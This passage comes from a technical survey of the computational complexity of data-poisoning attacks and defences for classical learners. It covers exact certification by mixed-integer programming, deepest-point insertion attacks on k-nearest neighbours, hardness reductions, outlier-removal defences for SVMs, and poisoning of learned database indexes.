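By contrast, Sosnin and colleagues model the learner completely in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They fix the initial weights and the order in which training uses the data, then write every training step as constraints in one large program. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each training label the attacker might change, variables for the weights after every step, and yes-or-no variables for the test predictions. It maximises the number of test errors, so it solves the budget form for many targets at once. Some constraints multiply two variables, such as a weight and an activation, so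 the program is quadratic, which makes it harder to solve than Gupta and colleagues' program.

At any moment, the solver has a best attack so far and a proven upper limit on what any attack can achieve. If it runs out of time, the attack still works and the limit is still a valid certificate. The gap between what the attack achieves and the limit, divided by the number of test points, acts as an additive ε. The user can't choose this ε in advance and learns it only when the solver stops.

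Sosnin and colleagues add a local search to find good attacks early. It swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones and retrains the model for each candidate. They also tighten the limits on the model's possible scores on test points. They tested both changes on 80 flowers from the Iris data, with an attacker who could replace whole training points. The tighter limits improved the certificate faster but hardly affected the attack. The local search quickly found strong attacks and greatly reduced the time needed to prove one optimal.

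These experiments use only linear models and data sets of 80 to 320 training points. For label flips, Sosnin and colleagues used 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, with nine features computed from the two coordinates. The solver proved attacks optimal for budgets of up to five flips within an hour on eight processor threads. There are about 79 million ways to flip at most five of 100 labels. The local search can prove optimality by trying every possibility for budgets of up to about four flips, so solving the full program handled only slightly larger budgets than exhaustive search.

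With six or more flips, the solver still produced valid certificates. Faster methods that bound the poisoning's effect one training step at a time could not guarantee a single correct prediction in any experiment. However, each exact certificate applies to only one choice of initial weights and data order, so retraining with a different random seed requires a new one.

Regression was easier for the solver. The squared-error loss has no threshold at which a point stops influencing the model, so the program needs no yes-or-no variables for the loss. On diabetes progression data, the solver found the best way to shift 50 of 320 numerical labels by up to 0.5 each to keep training from converging.

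## Attacks that insert points, and defences that remove them

Flipping a label leaves the training point where it is, so the attacker chooses from a finite list. An attacker who adds points must also choose where to put them, which makes the attack hard even for k = 1, where sorting is enough to find the best label flips. Defenders who remove suspicious points face a similar choice of which subset of the data to trust.

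### The deepest point among balls

In *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld consider an attacker who wants k-NN to give every point on a list of targets the same label. The attacker may insert b points with this label anywhere in space.

If k is 1, a new point changes a target's prediction when it is closer to the target than the nearest training point is. Let each target be the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its nearest training point. A new point then changes the predictions of exactly those targets whose balls contain it, so the best place for a single point is where the most balls overlap, called the *deepest point*.

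For example, suppose training points with the other label lie at −3 and 12 on a line, and the targets are at 0, 4 and 9. The balls are the intervals from −3 to 3, from −3 to 11 and from 6 to 12. A new point at 2 changes the first two targets and one at 7 changes the last two, but no single point changes all three.

For larger k, each target still has a ball, but the attacker may have to insert several copies of a point inside it. With two classes and an odd k, (k + 1)/2 copies are always enough.

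### Independent sets as overlapping balls

An *independent set* is a set of mutually unconnected vertices in a graph. Vartanian and colleagues translate the NP-hard problem of finding the largest one into a problem about balls, in a space with one dimension per vertex. The version below uses Euclidean distance and slightly different constants. For a graph with d vertices,

- each vertex i gets a ball of radius 1, centred at 1 on axis i;
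- each edge ij gets a ball centred at −1 on both axis i and axis j, with squared radius 2 − 1/(4d), so that it just misses the origin.

Multiplying out the distances shows that a point x lies in the ball of vertex i if ‖x‖² ≤ 2xᵢ, and in the ball of edge ij if ‖x‖² + 1/(4d) ≤ −2(xᵢ + xⱼ). The first condition requires xᵢ ≥ 0 and the second requires xᵢ + xⱼ < 0, so no point can lie in the ball of an edge and the balls of both its endpoints.

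Any independent set, on the other hand, gives a point x that lies in the ball of each of its vertices and the ball of every edge. The coordinates of x are 1/(4d) for vertices in the set and −1/(2d) for all others. Then ‖x‖² is at most 1/(4d), which satisfies the first condition for the vertices in the set. Every edge has at least one end outside the set, so xᵢ + xⱼ is at most −1/(4d), which satisfies the second.

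To turn the balls into an attack, put a target at each centre and a training point with the other label at the right distance from it, on the side away from the origin. The published proof uses d copies of each edge target, so each edge ball counts d times. Missing one edge ball then costs d, and all the vertex balls together cannot contribute more than d. The deepest point therefore lies in every edge ball, and its depth is

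|V|·|E| + M,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of vertices and edges and M is the size of the largest independent set. An attacker who could always find the best single point would thus find M.

Because the constant is so large, this proof does not rule out a PTAS. In a cubic graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges, the constant is 1,500,000 and M is at most 500, so a point that lies in every edge ball but in no vertex ball reaches more than 99.9 per cent of the optimum. The proof does rule out an FPTAS, because the score is a whole number no larger than the number of targets.

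The copies are unnecessary, and without them the same balls also rule out a PTAS. This derivation does not come from a published paper. If each edge ball is counted once, a point that lies in the balls of a set I of vertices and misses s edge balls has depth |I| + |E| − s. The ball of any edge with both ends in I is among the s missed, so removing one end of each such edge from I leaves an independent set of at least |I| − s vertices. The largest depth is therefore |E| + M, and a point that falls short of it by x gives an independent set of at least M − x vertices.

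In a cubic graph there are 2.5|V| targets, so a scheme with accuracy ε, additive or multiplicative, loses at most 2.5ε|V|. The vertices outside the independent set it yields form a vertex cover. If τ is the size of the smallest cover, which is at least |V|/2, this cover has at most

τ + 2.5ε|V| ≤ (1 + 5ε)·τ

vertices. As with label flips against k-NN, no polynomial-time scheme can guarantee this for every ε unless P = NP. Vartanian and colleagues ask whether some polynomial-time algorithm reaches a constant fraction of the best single point. The argument shows only that the fraction cannot be arbitrarily close to 1.

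### What fixed dimension allows

The construction needs as many dimensions as the graph has vertices. When the dimension d is fixed, an attacker can find the best single point exactly. Vartanian and colleagues cite a 1995 algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard that takes O(n^(d+1)) steps for n balls, because it tests about n^d candidate points against every ball.

The two-dimensional case shows why so few candidates are enough. The lowest point of the region where several discs overlap is either the lowest point of one disc or a point where two circles cross. For 50 discs there are at most 50 + 2·1,225 = 2,500 = 50² such points. In 32 dimensions, however, the corresponding bound of 50³² is about 2 × 10⁵⁴.

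Approximation therefore helps here mainly with speed. *On approximating the depth and related problems* uses random sampling to reduce the search to cases where the deepest point is shallow. Keeping each ball with probability q leaves a point of depth D in about qD balls, so the deepest point of a large enough sample probably has close to the greatest depth in the full set. *A Bouquet of Results on Maximum Range Sum* (2025) samples points instead of balls. For balls of equal size, testing on the order of n log n random points is enough to reach a fraction 1/2 − ε of the greatest depth, but the balls in an attack usually differ in size because some targets are closer to the training data than others.

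With equal balls and an unrestricted dimension, a PTAS exists if one relaxes the distance instead of the count. The deepest point among balls of radius ρ is the centre of a ball of radius ρ that contains as many targets as possible. A closely related problem asks for the smallest ball that contains at least k of n given points. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh report in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem* (2017) that Shenmaier proved this problem NP-hard by a reduction from finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph. According to *Towards the Methodology for Solving the Minimum Enclosing Ball and Related Problems* (2024), Shenmaier also found a PTAS that takes O(n^(1/ε²+1)·d) steps and returns a ball whose radius exceeds the minimum by at most a fraction ε. This approximation does not help the attacker, because a new point that is slightly too far from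 a target does not replace the target's old nearest neighbour.

The cell method for label flips can be adapted to inserting several points if k is 1 and all balls have radius 1, though this result is also not from a published paper. A random grid with cells of side 2d/ε cuts each ball with probability at most ε, so ignoring the cut balls loses at most ε·OPT on average. Within a cell, a number of new points that depends only on d and ε can reach every ball, and each point has only about nᵈ useful positions. The attacker can try all combinations of positions in each cell, then use a table to divide the budget among the cells. The exponent of n grows as ε shrinks, so this is a PTAS but not an EPTAS. When the balls differ in size, no single grid suits all of them.

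### An attack that can stop at any time

Vartanian and colleagues search for the deepest point by building sets of balls that share a point. They start with single balls, then test pairs, triples and so on, and test a set only if all its subsets with one ball fewer passed. An optimisation solver checks whether the balls in a set have a point in common. The method keeps the best point found so far, so the attacker can stop it at any time and still have a working attack. It finishes after the pairs if no two balls overlap, but goes through all 2ⁿ sets if all n balls coincide, even though any point inside them is then optimal.

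For a larger budget, the attack is greedy. It finds the best single location, inserts enough copies there, updates the training data and repeats. If every search finds the true optimum and all targets have the same desired label, the attack reaches at least a fraction

(1/k′)·(1 − 1/e), with k′ = ⌈k/2⌉,

of the best score. That is 63 per cent for k = 1, 32 per cent for k = 3 and 13 per cent for k = 9, whatever the budget.

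For k = 1, this is the classical greedy guarantee, because the number of balls that a set of points reaches has diminishing returns. This property fails for larger k, as it does for label flips. Inserting k′ copies of a point at a time restores it, but the attack then reaches fewer places. The proof compares the b points of the best attack with the b/k′ places where the greedy attack can insert copies. It divides the b points into k′ groups of at most ⌊b/k′⌋, which works only if k′ divides b. Otherwise, the same steps give a slightly smaller factor, ⌊b/k′⌋/b instead of 1/k′.

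The guarantee weakens but still holds if the search is imperfect. If each search finds a location with at least a fraction β of the best single location's gain, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−β). For k = 1 and β = 1/2, the attack reaches at least 39 per cent of the optimum.

### Fewer dimensions as a defence

In experiments with ten random targets drawn from a normal distribution, the best single point changed an average of 2.7 of the targets in two dimensions, 5.3 in eight and all ten in 32. Vartanian and colleagues therefore tested a defence that reduces the number of features before classification, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

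They attacked classifiers with k = 1 on images of handwritten digits (784 features, 10,000 training points) and sensor recordings of human activities (561 features, 6,000 training points). Each attacker had 50 targets. In both data sets, inserting just ten points changed the predictions for more than half of the targets.

Reducing the digits to 32 dimensions made the attack 26 per cent less effective with one inserted point and 12 per cent less effective with 20. The classifier's error rose only from 10.2 to 10.3 per cent. On the activity data, the attack became 8 to 11 per cent less effective, and the error rose from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent. With eight dimensions, the error was above 20 per cent on both data sets.

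These figures come from an attack limited to one minute per inserted point, so the true worst case could be more damaging. Vartanian and colleagues also point out that the defence makes the attacker's search easier by reducing the number of dimensions.

### Removing outliers before training

A defender who suspects that up to z of n training points are poisoned can look for the n − z points that fit together best. Ding, Yang and Huang (2021), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, study this for the one-class support vector machine, which separates the data from the origin with a flat boundary. The defender removes z points to maximize the margin, which is the boundary's distance from the origin. Poisoned points in their model may be new or have flipped labels.

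They prove the problem NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether ℓ variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause is three variables or their negations joined by "or". The data in the reduction have ℓ + 1 dimensions, one for each variable and one extra.

1. Each axis has a point at 1 and a point at −1. If both stay, the origin lies between them and the margin is zero. With z = ℓ + 1, the defender therefore has to remove exactly one point from each pair, and the choice for each variable makes it true or false.
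2. The points that remain on the axes allow a margin of 1/√(ℓ + 1).
3. Each clause adds a point with the value 3α on the extra axis, α on the axis of each variable in the clause and −α on the axis of each negated one, where α is a constant above 1/2. If the assignment satisfies the clause, its point lies beyond the boundary and the margin stays the same.
4. If the assignment makes all three parts of the clause false, their contributions cancel the 3α. The clause's point is then at a right angle to the direction of the boundary, and the margin has to shrink.

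The margin can therefore be 1/√(ℓ + 1) exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

With α = 1, one false clause in a formula with ℓ variables reduces the margin by a factor of at least √(1 + 1/(12(ℓ + 1))). The reduction is about 0.04 per cent for 99 variables and shrinks in proportion to 1/(ℓ + 1). An FPTAS could detect it by using a smaller ε for larger formulas, so no FPTAS exists unless P = NP. Ding and colleagues write that the result excludes a (1 − ε)-approximation for any given ε, but their proof does not show this, because a PTAS with ε fixed at 1 per cent would miss the reduction in all but the smallest formulas.

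The claim is still true, and the following simpler proof is not from a published paper. Given a graph, we place a point at −1 on each vertex's axis, and for each edge we add a point with the value 1 on the axes of both its ends. A positive margin requires weights that give every remaining point a positive score. As in the reduction for linear classifiers, each remaining edge point forces a positive weight on at least one of its ends, so the defender must have removed that vertex's point. The vertices whose points were removed, together with one end of each edge whose point was removed, therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, if the defender removes the points of the vertices in a cover, a weight of 2 for those vertices and −1 for all others gives every remaining point a positive score.

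So z removals can produce a positive margin exactly when the graph has a cover of at most z vertices. An algorithm that guarantees any fixed positive fraction of the best margin would have to find a positive margin whenever one exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

In both constructions, the best margin shrinks as the instance grows. If the margin h is a fixed fraction of the data's size, a variant of the perceptron argument for linear classifiers gives a PTAS. This derivation is also the report's own. The defender scales the data so that every point lies within 1 unit of the origin, and the perceptron adds a point to its weight vector w whenever that point's distance from the boundary is less than (1 − ε)h. On the points that the best solution keeps, T additions make w at least hT long. Once w is longer than 1/(εh), each addition lengthens it by at most (1 − ε/2)h.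 These two bounds are consistent only if T is at most 4/(εh)². The defender can therefore try every selection of that many points, with repetition, add each selection up to get w, and remove the z points with the lowest scores.

As a practical defence, Ding and colleagues use DBSCAN, a clustering method that treats points in dense regions as genuine and isolated ones as outliers. This works only if the clean data are dense enough everywhere. They prove a lower bound on the number of clean points this requires. The bound grows exponentially with the data's *doubling dimension* (the logarithm of the doubling constant) but does not depend on the number of features.

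### Removals that reverse a regression

The number of removals can also measure how fragile a scientific conclusion is. If a regression gives a positive estimate of a treatment's effect, the measure is the smallest number of observations whose removal makes that estimate zero or negative. This is a form of robustness r, with removals in place of flips. Moitra and Rohatgi study it for regressions with few features.

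The one-feature case, calculated for this report, shows why the number of features matters. With no constant term, the estimated slope is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², whose sign depends only on the numerator. To make the slope zero or negative, the auditor sorts the points by xᵢyᵢ and removes those with the largest products until the removed products add up to at least the original total. The contributions in the kernel example (6, 5, 4, 2 and −1) require four removals, compared with two flips.

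With several features, each removal also changes the other coefficients, so the order of the products is no longer reliable. If the auditor knew what those coefficients would be when the effect reaches zero, the regression equations would be linear in the weights of the observations. Linear programming could then find the least total weight to remove, provided that observations can be partly removed. But the auditor has to search for the unknown coefficients, and the running time of a grid search grows exponentially with their number.

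Choosing which points to discard so that the rest fit well is also hard. Ding and colleagues report that in 2014 Mount and others proved a hardness result for linear regression with outliers. For principal component analysis with outliers, a 2019 result by Simonov and others rules out even a constant-factor approximation if the exponential time hypothesis holds.

### Poisoned keys in a learned index

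Recent work on databases shows that, in one dimension, the structure of an optimal attack can help when greedy insertion fails. A *learned index* finds a record by predicting the position of its key in a sorted list. The simplest version fits a straight line to the positions, and larger errors in the fit make searches longer. An attacker who inserts a key also moves every later key up by one position.

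Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, give an example with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The attacker wants to maximise the mean squared error. The best single insertion is 12, and the greedy attack then adds 10. The best pair is 37 and 38. Working out the errors from these keys shows how narrowly the greedy attack goes wrong:

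| Inserted keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12 | 0.2984 |
| 37 | 0.2978 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 | 0.602 |

An earlier study of this attack had found no case in which exhaustive search did better than the greedy method.

Sato and colleagues prove that in every optimal attack, each inserted key is next to an original key or connected to one by a chain of other inserted keys. If a block of inserted keys had gaps on both sides, moving it in at least one direction would increase the error. The attacker therefore only has to decide how many keys to add on each side of every original key. For n original keys and λ insertions, this leaves at most C(2n − 2 + λ, λ) possibilities. With 50 keys and five insertions, that is about 88 million, however far apart the keys are. Trying every free position would mean testing about 6 × 10¹² combinations if the keys ranged from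 0 to 1,000, and more over a wider range.

With this shortcut, Sato and colleagues computed the true optimum in 3,000 small cases. The greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3 per cent of that optimum. In every case, some attack made up of at most three blocks of keys, one at each end and one in between, was optimal, but specially constructed examples show that this is not always true.

The number of possibilities still grows quickly with the budget. For larger attacks, allowing duplicate keys and letting the attacker respond to a fixed slope gives an upper limit on the error. The worst response then puts all the inserted keys on one original key or at the two ends, so there are few cases to check. With 1,000 keys, the greedy attack reached at least 80 per cent of this limit in all 6,000 trials and 97 per cent on average. Like the limits from the cell method for k-NN, this bounds the loss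 only after the attack.

If the attacker maximises the largest error instead of the average, the greedy method can fail at its first step. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) describes seven keys for which the best pair of insertions is 33 and 34, but neither is a best single insertion. At least one optimal attack still has the connected structure.

The PGM-index uses many line segments, each with a limited error, and an attacker tries to make it use more. Inserting 10 per cent more keys increased the number of segments by a factor of up to 120. On every data set tested, the proven upper limit was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved, so the attack reached at least 52 per cent of the optimum.
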